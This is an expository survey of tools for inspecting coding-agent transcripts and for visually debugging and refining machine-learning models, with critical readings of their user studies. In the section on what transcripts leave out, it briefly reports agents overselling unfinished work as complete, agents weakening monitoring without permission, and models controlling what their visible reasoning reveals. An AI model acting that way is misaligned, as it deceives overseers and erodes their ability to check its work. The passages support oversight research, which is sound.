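An attribution graph explains the choice of a single next token. An AI agent makes thousands of such choices in a row, and an early mistake may not show until much later. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model, a set of tools such as file search or a test runner, and an ordinary program that connects them. The program sends the model a prompt, receives a proposed action, runs the matching tool and adds the tool's output to the next prompt. The record of this loop, including the model's reasoning, its actions and their results, is called the agent's trajectory or transcript.

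A typical run repeats the loop several dozen times. Hutter and Pradel cite average lengths of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent. The final result shows little of what happened during the run. An agent that failed to fix a bug may have edited the wrong file, misread a test result or run out of time, and each problem needs a different repair.

### Strategies in a video game

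Researchers faced a similar problem with networks that play games. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2018) examines deep Q-networks, which learn Atari games by trial and error. Its main example is Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. From the latest screens s, the network computes a value Q(s, a) for each possible action a, an estimate of the points still to come. Training moves this value towards

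r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation after the action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less.

A line chart of the score shows that the agent improves during training, but not what it does differently. DQNViz also shows the agent's play in individual epochs, or stages of training. One view draws the paddle's position as a line over time, so waiting, steady movement and jitter have different shapes. Users can search the sequence of actions for a pattern and group similar stretches of play. This lets them see strategies emerge, such as digging a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall.

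In one epoch of 25,000 steps, the agent spent many steps on paddle movements that earned no points. Not all of these were wasted, because a movement that brings the paddle under the ball can lead to a later reward. With γ = 0.99, a brick hit 50 steps later still counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its points. An analyst can tell such a movement from pointless shuttling by looking at the line of paddle positions, but not by counting unrewarded steps. The designers also used repeated patterns to decide when the agent should make a random move, which can free it from a loop.

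Breakout has only a few actions, so a tool can give each one its own colour. An agent built on a language model can write any command or sentence, so a tool has to sort the agent's steps into categories before drawing them.

### Timelines and graphs

The simplest display is a row of coloured marks. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) draws one small rectangle for each turn of a coding agent, in order from left to right. Fixed rules classify the turns by their commands as finding files, reading, writing or running programs. A graph below the row shows how many tokens each turn used, separating the model's own text from tool output.

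Kawamoto and colleagues ran the same agent ten times on each of two real bug reports. For the first bug, they compared two runs that took a similar approach. In one, the agent repeatedly ran tests after its edits, and in the other it made several edits and ran no tests afterwards. For the second bug, they picked two runs with high token use. In one, the model wrote a long text in which it kept reconsidering how to repair the bug. In the other, the agent read very large files. A developer might address the repeated reconsidering by telling the agent to settle on a plan, and the large files by telling it to read only part of a file.

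Kawamoto and colleagues did not assess whether any of these runs fixed the bug, so they can't show that the missing tests mattered. They also chose the runs they compared and have not yet measured how often the sorting rules are right.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns an agent's run into a graph in which repeated actions share a node, so a loop appears as arrows returning to the same place. On a timeline, the same loop looks like a long stretch of similar marks. Colours show whether the agent is looking for the fault, repairing it or checking the repair. A command's colour can depend on when the agent runs it, because running the tests before an edit helps to find the fault, while running them afterwards checks the repair. A second chart combines many runs and shows how often agents moved from each phase to the next.

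Across 3,973 runs, the transcripts averaged 35,664 lines and the graphs about 35 nodes. Merging repeated actions reduced the graphs by only about 15% on average, so most of the reduction in length comes from hiding the text inside the nodes. A user still has to open a node and read its text to find out what went wrong there.

Jyu and colleagues asked five people to find runs with certain properties, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool output of more than 20,000 characters. They answered correctly in 2 of 25 attempts with a command-line viewer and in 21 of 25 with the graphs. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The questions also suit a visual search, as Jyu and colleagues acknowledge, and a short script could answer several of them. The result shows that people can find things faster in the graphs, but the study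 didn't test whether they can explain why a run failed.

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen et al., 2026) comes closer to explaining a run by labelling the links between steps. Its graph has separate nodes for thoughts, actions and results. When a test fails, for example, *TraceView* labels the link to the agent's next thought "informative" if the agent uses the failure to plan a repair, or "misinterpretation" if it draws the wrong conclusion. Users can then hide everything except, say, the misinterpretations.

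People have to supply these labels, and in an earlier project it took months to label about 14,000 pairs of steps from 120 runs. TraceView makes the labelling more convenient but does not automate it. Five researchers who tried the tool gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for efficiency compared with raw logs. Their ratings for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. The survey did not measure whether they identified the causes of failures correctly.

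### Pausing and editing a run

A developer may suspect from a graph that one bad message made a run go wrong. To test this, the developer has to change the message and let the agent continue from there, much as a user of the What-If Tool edits one value and runs the model again. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that does this for teams of agents that send each other messages. The developer can edit an earlier message and restart the team from that point, and an overview shows how the original and edited conversations branch. In a study with 14 participants, being able to go back and edit messages proved important for debugging.

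AgentStepper brings similar controls to single coding agents. It shows the run as two parallel chats, one between the agent program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. Another language model condenses each message to one sentence, and a click opens the full text. The developer can pause the run before or after any message and edit the prompt, the model's response, the tool call or the tool's output. AgentStepper saves the state of the code after every tool call, so the developer can see which lines changed. Hutter and Pradel connected it to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

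A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one success after editing a run doesn't show that the edit helped. If an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts from a certain point, a new attempt after a useless edit still has a 40% chance of success, and three new attempts have about a 6% chance of all succeeding. Developers therefore need to compare several continuations with the edit to several without it.

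Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper with twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates. Six used the tool and six read the log files in an ordinary code editor. Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one run. They then had 12 minutes for each of two failed runs to find a bug in the agent program. The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user, who already knew the two agents, from the bug tasks.

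| Measure | Log files | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug in RepairAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the bug in ExecutionAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Both bug tasks together | 2 of 12 (17%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Median score on the 14 questions | 64% | 67% |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The denominators of 12 and 10 count attempts, two per person. Hutter and Pradel report statistically significant differences for both bug tasks, but the counts for either task alone are too small to support this. Four of eleven people found each bug. If the tool made no difference, three or more of those four would be AgentStepper users about 20% of the time. Pooling the tasks lowers this to about 5%, but treats two attempts by the same person as independent. The study is encouraging evidence that AgentStepper has a large effect on bug finding, but the size of that effect is very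 uncertain.

The three-point gain in comprehension is small compared with the spread within each group, where people familiar with agents generally scored higher, so a moderate benefit or a moderate harm is still possible. The fall in frustration is larger and appears in all three tasks, though it was statistically significant only for the RepairAgent bug. Participants also knew which tool they had, and people may rate a new interface favorably when its makers are running the study.

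In the RepairAgent task, the tool call returned a success message even though a bug had prevented the agent's change from reaching the code. Someone reading the log would see the message and move on, but AgentStepper's record of the code showed that nothing had changed. This detail makes the result on bugs more believable. The benefit in this case came from information that is very hard to extract from the log, so viewers that only rearrange log text might not provide it.

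Developers may also want to intervene while an agent is still working. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) shows running agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. The user can open a desk to see the agent's activity, files and time spent on each step, and can interrupt the agent with new instructions. In a study, eight people answered questions about one run in AgentGUI and another in the agent's own dashboard, with half starting on each. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, or about 84% if one dashboard score of 50% is excluded. Because each person used both interfaces and the order varied, this comparison is better controlled than the one for Graphectory Viewer, but it too mainly measures how quickly people find information.

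AgentGUI can also use a language model to audit a run. The model compares the agent's files with the task and gives the agent feedback on what is missing. With one small model as the agent, 22 of 50 runs were complete before the audit and 39 afterwards. But AgentGUI audited only incomplete runs, so the number of complete runs could not fall. A fairer test would compare the audit with a prompt telling the agent to continue. The automatic scorer also checked only whether the required files were present, not their quality.

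### Searching many transcripts

A developer testing an agent may have thousands of runs, too many to read one at a time. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, uses language models to read them. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains the procedure. A database query first selects runs, such as 100 failed ones. A language model then reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. Finally, a single model call groups all 100 answers by cause. Users can inspect the prompts and results of every step and can require their approval before a reading step runs.

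The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout also applies a question to a whole collection of transcripts. Its scanners either use a language model to examine each transcript or search for a fixed text pattern, and can flag refusals, faulty test environments or signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Pattern search is cheaper and returns the same result every time, but it misses anything the agent phrased differently.

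These searches often reveal faults in the test rather than the agent. Transluce used Docent on InterCode, a set of computer security exercises, and found that the agent was calling software packages that were not installed. Installing them raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%, which is good evidence that the missing packages had caused some of the failures. The model had not changed, so the earlier score had understated its ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a similar check on security exercises, combining manual reading of selected transcripts with a description of the whole collection.

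Rare behaviours are harder to count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain one, and the model reading them catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag 90 real cases and 198 false ones, so only 31% of its findings are correct. An analyst can find the false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but has to read a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the model missed. Finding none in a sample of 100 would still be compatible with a rate of 3%, or roughly 300 missed cases. As with slices, an analyst who asks enough questions will also find some differences between groups by chance.

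### Why GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower

Transluce used Docent to examine an unexpected result on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands. GPT-5.1 Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, although the same agent program ran both.

The Transluce documentation includes the request that started the analysis. Docent had to find the tasks on which GPT-5.1 Codex did worse on average than GPT-5 Codex, and compare a failed run on each with GPT-5 Codex's successful runs. It then had to list the main kinds of failure and consider whether GPT-5 Codex had succeeded because it avoided them. This last step matters because a failed run may contain many odd actions that had no effect on the outcome. The analysis also has to look for the point where the runs diverged, which a side-by-side comparison of two answers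 does not require.

3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, attributes the deficit to time-outs, not weaker performance. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. The instructions never mentioned a time limit, so neither model could plan around one.

The percentages fit this explanation but don't prove it. If GPT-5 Codex solved 40% of the tasks and every run that timed out failed, it solved 40 / 71 = 56% of the runs it finished. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.1 Codex, at 33.5% overall, solved 33.5 / 51 = 66% of the runs it finished, which would make it look like the better model. However, agents probably finish easy tasks in time more often than hard ones, so the model with more time-outs is left with an easier set of finished runs. The time-out rates also differ by 20 points, three times the difference in scores, so GPT-5.1 Codex must either have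 been going to fail many of the additional timed-out tasks anyway or have made up the loss elsewhere.

The request is also biased, because it selects tasks on which the newer model did worse, some of them by chance, and leaves out those on which it improved. The most direct test of whether the time limits caused the gap would be to run both models again on all tasks with longer limits and see if the gap closes. A second set of runs, with the original limits stated in the instructions, would show whether GPT-5.1 Codex can work faster when given the limit.

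Whether a time-out counts as poor performance depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat the time limits as part of the test. In September 2025, they withdrew the score of an agent whose developers had allowed 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks had a limit of five (Terminal-Bench, 2025). A user who can wait may still prefer the slower model. The maintainers have also corrected faults in 28 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The largest gains came on tasks where outdated software, unsuitable resources or wrong specifications had caused failures. Many of the corrections came from user reports, and the paper's acknowledgements include the Docent team.

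### What a transcript leaves out

Docent's reports cite the runs behind their claims, so readers can check them. But each step can cite only the material it received. If the final step received summaries, it cites those, and the reader has to go back another step to reach the transcripts. An error in a summary can pass into the final report with a citation attached. Automatic labels for features carry a similar risk, since one model's description becomes the evidence for the next model.

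Such errors are likely in long runs. Zhao and colleagues note that even leading language models located only a small fraction of the errors in TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark of agent transcripts. The model that writes AgentStepper's one-sentence summaries receives the previous message along with the current one and describes only what is new. This removes a lot of repetition, but a mistake that stays in the prompt from one turn to the next may appear in only one summary.

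The transcript can also contain false statements by the agent. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, model judges looked for agents that severely oversold their success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete. They found this in 1.8% of 4,788 transcripts from a public collection (about 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 from Transluce's own work. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of the honest transcripts in the public collection, more than half of those 86 would be false alarms, so the rate depends heavily on the judges' accuracy. An agent's closing message is weak evidence that it finished the task, and test results and the changed files are better.

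An agent's written reasoning is incomplete evidence too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A link in TraceView from a thought to an action therefore describes how two pieces of text relate, and the action's actual cause may appear in neither. A developer can test the link by removing or changing the thought in a debugger and rerunning the agent several times from that point. If its actions stay the same, the thought probably had little influence on them.

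Actions leave more reliable evidence, but only if something records them. A log may contain the command that started a program but not what the program then did to other files. AgentStepper's saved copies of the code show some of these effects, but they don't cover network messages or changes on another machine. Agents can also interfere with the record. Transluce's judges flagged 1.9% of 4,990 public transcripts for severe cases in which an agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Developers who want to rely on a transcript later therefore need to store it where the agent can't change it.

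## From what the user sees to a changed model

An agent debugger lets a developer change one message and see what happens next. Most developers need lasting changes, such as new labels, different input variables or training settings, a different architecture, or a better prompt. A developer can get the idea for any of these from a display, but someone still has to make the change and test the result.

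### How often a finding leads to a change

Xing and colleagues counted such changes in their July 2026 survey of papers from IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, for the years 2016 to 2025. They took 198 papers from sessions on related subjects and found 57 more by searching titles. After reading all 255, they kept the 184 that present a visual analytics tool through which people can interact with the process of building or using a model.

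Six coders classified the papers under 24 headings covering the model, the display, the interaction and the user's actions. For 41 papers, two coders worked independently and agreed on 94.21% of the entries. That figure includes agreement by chance, which can be high when most tools share an option. A single coder classified most of the other papers, and a second person checked doubtful cases and a random sample.

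| What the paper reports | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| An action inside the tool | 60.3% | 111 |
| An action outside the tool | 12.5% | 23 |
| An action the authors only envisage | 12.0% | 22 |
| No action | 15.2% | 28 |

These counts are based on what the papers describe and don't measure whether the models improved. The survey also left out tools without human interaction, so the share of tools that support an action is probably lower across the field. When people acted outside the tool, they mostly set parameters (13 workflows), wrote code (11) or supplied data (11). A paper can have a good reason to report no action. For example, an outside auditor may have no authority to change the model.

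Of the 184 papers, 118 deal only with developing models. The most common action in these papers is tuning hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the size of each learning step. Xing and colleagues found it in 39 workflows, where a workflow is one path from displayed data to an action and a paper can contain several. Users changed input variables in 28 workflows, selected examples in 25 and edited data in 20. They changed the architecture in only about 15 papers, switched to another learning algorithm in about 12 and set a new training objective in about 10. Tuning is probably more common because a hyperparameter is usually a single number, so a tool can offer a slider and start a new run, whereas adding a layer means rewriting code.

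### Correcting labels from a few trusted examples

*Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, by Xiang, Ye and colleagues, describes DataDebugger, a tool for datasets with too many wrong labels to fix by hand. Their main test used 37,497 pictures of clothing from shopping websites, in 14 classes. The labels came from sellers' descriptions, and only 61.73% were correct. The dataset includes verified labels, so the team could check every correction against them.

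The user checks a small number of pictures, called trusted items, and the program spreads what it learns from them to the rest. The method comes from Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*. It looks for the smallest set of label changes after which a classifier trained on the corrected data gets the trusted items right. In DataDebugger's version, each training picture i receives a probability δᵢⱼ of belonging to class j, and the program minimises

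(1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(x̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ, θ) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢⱼ ℓ(xᵢ, j, θ) + (γ/n) Σᵢ (1 − δᵢ,ₒ).

Here θ stands for the weights of a classifier trained on the new labels, and ℓ is its loss. The first term penalises errors on the m trusted pictures x̃ᵢ with labels ỹᵢ, weighted by the user's confidence cᵢ. The second penalises disagreement between the classifier and the new labels of the n training pictures. The third penalises label changes, where δᵢ,ₒ is the probability that picture i keeps its original label and γ sets the strength of the penalty. One matrix calculation in the original algorithm took more than 100 hours for 10,000 pictures. Xiang and colleagues use a simpler classifier and test similar changes in groups, which shortens the wait to minutes.

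A t-SNE plot coloured by label helps the user choose which pictures to check. To limit clutter, it first shows only a sample, favouring pictures whose neighbours mostly have other labels. In a test on 10,000 clothing pictures, a sample of 3,000 kept 32% of these outliers, compared with 20% to 22% for the other sampling methods. Most outliers therefore appear only when the user zooms in.

One of the experts who had advised the team worked through four rounds. In the first, the expert accepted 100 suggested pictures and corrected 36 of their labels. For comparison, the expert verified equal numbers of pictures that the program had chosen without the plot.

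| Round | Trusted pictures, total | Labels the program changed | Correct labels | Correct labels, automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 61.73% | 61.73% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,961 | 69.14% | 68.93% |
| 2 | 189 | 4,372 | 71.28% | 70.11% |
| 3 | 229 | 2,810 | 74.21% | 71.23% |
| 4 | 306 | 1,317 | 75.02% | 72.44% |

Checking less than 1% of the pictures corrected about 5,000 labels overall. Automatic selection accounted for 10.7 of the 13.3 points gained, so most of the benefit came from the verified labels and the algorithm. Interactive selection added 2.6 points, or roughly 970 labels, but the size of that difference is uncertain because there was only one expert and one run of each procedure.

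The program also made many wrong changes. In the first round, it changed 7,961 labels, but the number of correct labels rose by only about 2,800, so at most about two thirds of the changes were right. In one part of the plot, it relabeled a cluster of jackets as down coats. The expert zoomed in, saw that this part contained no trusted pictures and added 25 there and in the surrounding region.

The expert stopped when the plot and the number of corrections had stabilised, but a quarter of the labels were still wrong. A tidy plot is a poor reason to stop, because DataDebugger moves each relabelled picture towards others with its new label, whether or not that label is right. Checking a random sample of the changed labels would be safer. Xiang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not train a new classifier on them, so their test does not show how the corrections would change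 a model.

Later work reduces the labour. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (2023) presents Reweighter, which changes how much each example counts in training. In the paper's own comparison, experts needed an average of 0.57 hours with Reweighter and 1.49 hours with DataDebugger to reach comparable performance. A trained classifier can also help users find suspicious labels. Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018) used this approach in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* to find errors in well-known benchmark datasets.

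Xing and colleagues found 36 tools that let users assign or correct labels, and 22 of these display neither the true nor the predicted labels directly. They recommend showing the model's prediction, which draws attention to disagreements. But users who see the prediction first may simply accept it, and how to balance this risk against the benefit is an open question.

### Changing input variables

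Users can also add, remove or transform the model's inputs, as with the edge filter in the street-number repair. However, a display that rates variables one at a time can make two useful variables look unnecessary. If the data include both a person's age and year of birth, removing either one doesn't hurt the model, but removing both may make it much worse. The developer therefore has to retrain the model and rate the remaining variables again after each removal.

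### Seeing a fault during training

Training can fail before there is a model to evaluate. *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presents DGMTracker, which was designed for networks that generate data. In these networks, the loss sometimes becomes infinite or not a number (NaN). The cause may be a single unit whose error has spread through the network. One expert usually capped the gradients or weights, but this slows training and does not always work.

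DGMTracker follows the steps experts otherwise take with printed numbers to find the cause of a training failure. The user picks the moment of failure on the loss curve and sees a diagram of the layers, each with a small chart of its average, highest and lowest activations around that moment. If the activations jump at the moment of failure, the layer may be the cause, but if they are steady until then and erratic afterwards, the problem probably started elsewhere.

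The user then opens a layer to see curves of how individual activations changed over time. A network can have millions of these curves, so the program draws a sample that keeps the unusual ones. Once the user selects a suspicious unit, the program estimates how much other units contributed to its output. This narrows the search, and the developer can test the suspected cause by changing it and retraining.

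*DeepEyes* covers the whole cycle, from a fault seen during training to a smaller network. Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) used it on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters, followed by layers of 500 and 10 units. Filters are pattern detectors, called channels in Summit.

The user first needs to know which layers have stabilised enough to examine. For each of many small patches of the training images, the program rescales a layer's activations to add up to 1 and computes their perplexity. In a layer of 20 filters, the perplexity is 1 if only one filter responds to a patch and 20 if all respond equally. A histogram of these values keeps shifting while the layer is learning, and the user can inspect the layer once the histogram stops changing.

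A heatmap of the first layer showed that 10 of the 20 filters hardly responded to any patch, and that several others responded strongly to all of them. Neither kind helps the network tell digits apart. The layer of 500 units also contained inactive and duplicate units. Pezzotti and colleagues therefore cut the first layer to 10 filters and the larger layer to 100 units, which removed four fifths of the larger layer's weights. The original and reduced networks both reached 98.2% accuracy after 2,000 training steps.

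Inactive units can call for different repairs. In the CNNVis case, they had stalled training, and the expert got it working again with batch normalization. Pezzotti and colleagues' digit classifier performed equally well without its inactive units, which supports removing them. But a digit classifier has plenty of spare capacity, so removing the same number of units without consulting the visualization might not have hurt performance either. The study did not test this.

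Their medical example is stronger. A network for finding dividing cells in images of tumour tissue had two final layers, and the display showed that the first already separated the classes. Pezzotti and colleagues removed that layer and connected the output layer directly to the convolutional layers. Accuracy stayed at 95.9%, and the smaller network was much faster. When they told the network's designers, they learned that the designers had independently reached the same conclusion after several blind modifications. This supports the diagnosis and suggests that the tool could have saved the designers some of those attempts.

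Developers often adapt a trained network to a new task instead of training one from scratch. In a third example, Pezzotti and colleagues watched an object classifier learn to recognise 20 styles of image. Its early colour and edge detectors remained useful, but a later layer hardly responded to images labelled "Geometric Composition". They concluded that this layer needed to learn new patterns, but did not report retraining a network differently as a result. *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution* (Prasad, Vilanova and Pezzotti, 2024) later extended monitoring during training to generative models, which are prone to biases and inefficiencies.

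### Removing filters under human guidance

Developers also shrink finished networks to fit them on phones and other small devices. In pruning, a program removes the least important filters and trains the network a little longer to recover its accuracy, then repeats both steps. *CNNPruner* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lets a person decide how much to remove each time.

Testing every filter by removing it would take too long, so the program estimates the effect on the loss L as

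sensitivity = |(∂L/∂f) × f|,

where f is the filter's output. If the output is 3 and the loss changes by 0.02 for each unit of output, removing the filter should change the loss by about 0.06. For unimportant filters, this estimate varies with the order of the training images. The program therefore repeats it five times and records how much each filter's rank moves around its average, which Li and colleagues call instability. Filters with low sensitivity and high instability are the first candidates for removal.

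In the main example, a network with 2,200 filters told cats from dogs with 92.76% accuracy, and the user wanted to keep accuracy above 92.5%. In the display, half of the filters appeared to account for only 6% of the total sensitivity, so the user removed those first. Accuracy then fluctuated a lot during the recovery, and the user removed only a quarter in the next round. After eight rounds, the network could no longer meet the target, so the user went back one step, to 201 filters. A simple estimate from the earlier results suggested a final cut to 182.

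The network shrank from 26.30 MB to 188 KB and needed 98.58% less computation per image. Its accuracy was 92.64%, with six fewer correct answers on the 5,000 test images. But those images also guided the decision about when to stop, so the drop in accuracy may be larger on new images.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the person. An automatic procedure that halved the network each time, followed by the same estimate, needed 110 passes through the training data, compared with 91 for the guided one. Li and colleagues concede that automatic pruning in 1% steps would give a better result than halving but take more computing. The number of passes also excludes the user's time, and two experts who tried the tool needed about an hour to become familiar with it. For a small digit classifier, the automatic procedure met the target without guidance.

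People have more to contribute when some errors matter more than others. In another example, a network sorted photographs into six kinds of scene. Pruning lowered its overall accuracy only slightly but made it much worse at recognising buildings. The user looked at the photographs of buildings that the network now misclassified and at pictures of what each filter responded to. Two of the filters marked for removal captured the buildings clearly, while two that would stay produced mostly noise, so the user kept the first two and removed the others instead.

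Li and colleagues then ran each plan ten times, which few studies in this field do. Average accuracy on buildings was 81.46% with the original plan and 86.17% with the new one, so luck in a single run can't explain the difference. However, the user had chosen the filters by looking at some of the same test photographs, which may exaggerate the gain.

Overall accuracy rose only from 85.18% to 85.30%. According to the published counts, the new plan produced about 21 more correct answers on buildings but about 17 fewer across the other five classes, a net gain of about 4. This trade is worthwhile if buildings matter most, which only someone who knows the network's purpose can judge.

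### Why evaluation gets most of the attention

Among the 118 development papers, 95 workflows show evaluation results. Only 33 show data preparation, 27 training and 25 the choices made before training, and a workflow can show several of these. Xing and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how much material evaluation produces, such as scores, errors and predictions. They object that tools mostly reveal symptoms, although many failures begin with wrong labels, rare classes or data that differ from the data the model is later used on.

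The counts somewhat overstate the neglect, because an evaluation display can reveal faults in the data, such as the mislabelled photographs in the hair study. In the pruning example, the newly misclassified photographs included a street scene labelled "buildings".

Li and colleagues recommend removing that photograph from the test set, but looking for doubtful labels only among the errors can inflate accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 2,550 of 3,000 test images, and 20 of the images have doubtful labels, of which it gets half right. A user who inspects only the errors will find and remove ten of them, which raises accuracy from 85.0% to 85.3% without any change to the network. A fair check has to include the images that the network classified correctly.

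Evaluation can also miss a fault that the training and test data share, such as the swapped health measurements that a user of the What-If Tool discovered. Xing and colleagues therefore want tools to show missing values, class balance and annotator agreement before training begins. Another open problem is how to show the likely effect of a data change before the user spends hours retraining.

Users also need a record of what they have tried, because otherwise it is hard to tell which of several changes helped. Only about 15 of the surveyed papers describe tools that let users save, restore or manage runs. CNNPruner draws every version of a network as a branch of a tree, and DataDebugger lets the user return to an earlier round.

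### Editing the prompt instead of the model

The survey also shows a move away from changing models. Xing and colleagues roughly estimate that about 80% of papers from 2016 to 2018 dealt only with development, compared with about half from 2022 to 2025. Tools for models already in use account for much of the difference. Typed prompts were almost absent before 2022 but appear in 20 papers from 2024 and 2025, often alongside clicking and dragging. Over the same period, the share of papers that let users act inside the tool rose to roughly 65%, partly because editing a prompt counts as an action.

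PromptIDE, a 2022 tool whose developers included Hendrik Strobelt, who also worked on LSTMVis, lets users write variations of a prompt, try them on a few examples and then compare the promising ones on a larger set. The larger set matters because the highest-scoring of many prompts tends to look better than it is. If ten prompts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the highest score on 50 examples will be about 80% on average. A developer who adopts that prompt should still expect 70% on new examples, and has to test it on examples that weren't used to choose it to see this.

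Most tools give less help than this. Xing and colleagues describe the usual interface as a text box and an output, with almost nothing to show why a prompt worked or failed. They suggest marking which parts of a prompt influenced which parts of the answer. They propose attention weights as one way to do this, but these are weak evidence of influence.

Whether prompt editing counts as refinement depends on how the edited prompt is used. The 2017 definition, written with training in mind, describes refinement as improving a model's performance and robustness. Editing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. But if a developer puts the same instruction before every request, the system behaves differently on all inputs, much as if the developer had changed a setting. The developer can then test whether it performs better on new examples, so this use fits the purpose of the definition.

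Rewording a request until one answer is satisfactory improves that answer but leaves the model unchanged for the next user. Xing and colleagues take a broader view, treating a language model as a collection of models from which each prompt selects one. By that reasoning, every question to a chatbot would count as refining it, and the term "refinement" would no longer distinguish a repair from ordinary use.

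Prompts take effect at once, are easy to undo and don't require access to the weights, but their effects are harder to confine. In the CLIC experiment, an instruction to print less also changed much else in Claude's programs. A prompt can also stop working when the provider replaces the model, and it can't reliably supply knowledge that the model lacks. To fix such faults, developers may need to train the model further on examples of the failure. None of the surveyed tools turns failed prompts into training data.

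## Whether the tools help the people who use them

A developer who corrects labels or edits a prompt with a visual tool may end up with a better model, but might have done as well with a spreadsheet, a few lines of code or an automatic search. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers have to decide what kind of help they expect and compare the tool with what people would do without it.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) names two measurable benefits of understanding a model correctly. People and the model can perform better together on a task, and people can become better at debugging the model. Tools might also save time or help users judge when to trust a model. Researchers need a different study to test for each of these four benefits.

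| Benefit | Study that could show it | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | People with and without the tool look for faults that the researchers planted or can check | An expert finds a pattern plausible |
| Better models | People change models with and without the tool, and researchers test the results on new data | A model improves after one expert's change |
| Less time | Both groups do the same task, and researchers count errors as well as minutes | Users feel that they worked faster |
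| Well-placed trust | People see sound and faulty models, and researchers check whether their confidence differs | Users trust the model more |

Studies should assign the tool at random, because skilled people might otherwise be more likely to choose it. If every participant uses both the tool and the method it is compared with, half should start with each, since practice helps on the second attempt. Trust is the hardest benefit to test. A tool that raises people's trust in every model will mislead them whenever the model is faulty.

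### What 52 papers measured

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined how often papers on VIS4ML tools provide such evidence. They started with the 259 papers in the survey by Yuan and colleagues and added 155 from a keyword search covering 2020 to 2022. They kept papers that presented an interactive visualization, explained how people could use it to change a model or its data, stated design goals and included some evaluation. They analysed 52 of the 76 papers that qualified, spending two to three hours on each. The sample includes the papers on CNNVis, LSTMVis, Summit, DeepEyes, DataDebugger, DECE and the What-If Tool.

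| What the paper contains | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| An action that someone actually took | 27 |
| An action taken by an expert | 15 |
| A description or measurement of an action's effect | 19 |
| A measurement of users' performance | 8 |

Of the 52 papers, 27 report an actual action, but in 12 of these only the authors acted, as part of their own demonstrations. Another 15 papers describe an action that someone might take, and ten describe none. In all, 33 papers give no concrete evidence that the tool affected a model. Eight papers measured performance, but not all of them compared people with and without the tool. The DataDebugger paper, for example, reports only the accuracy of the labels in one expert's session.

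These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because the selection criteria favoured papers about changing models. The figures also depend on individual judgement. The two researchers coded five papers together and then divided the sample between them, so most papers had only one coder.

### Familiar data, familiar experts

Subramonyam and Hullman object to how the papers use this evidence, because many demonstrate a tool on data that researchers already know very well. Nine used ImageNet, seven CIFAR-10 and six MNIST. A team that knows which patterns to expect can keep adjusting its tool until those patterns appear, and the tool may still miss faults in unfamiliar data. Known patterns are useful for checking that a display works, as the nested parentheses were for LSTMVis, but finding them again is weak evidence that the tool helps people discover anything. The CNNVis team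 reported that MNIST was too simple to teach them much about diagnosis.

The experts who evaluate a tool often know it already. In forty papers, researchers consulted experts to work out what the tool should do, and in several of these the same experts then evaluated it. In three papers, the authors were the experts. Someone who asked for a particular chart will probably understand and like it, whereas a newcomer may do neither. Most papers also give little detail about what a user needs to know. One describes a user unfamiliar with complex modelling, although the tool required that person to interpret residuals (the model's errors on single examples) and parameter weights.

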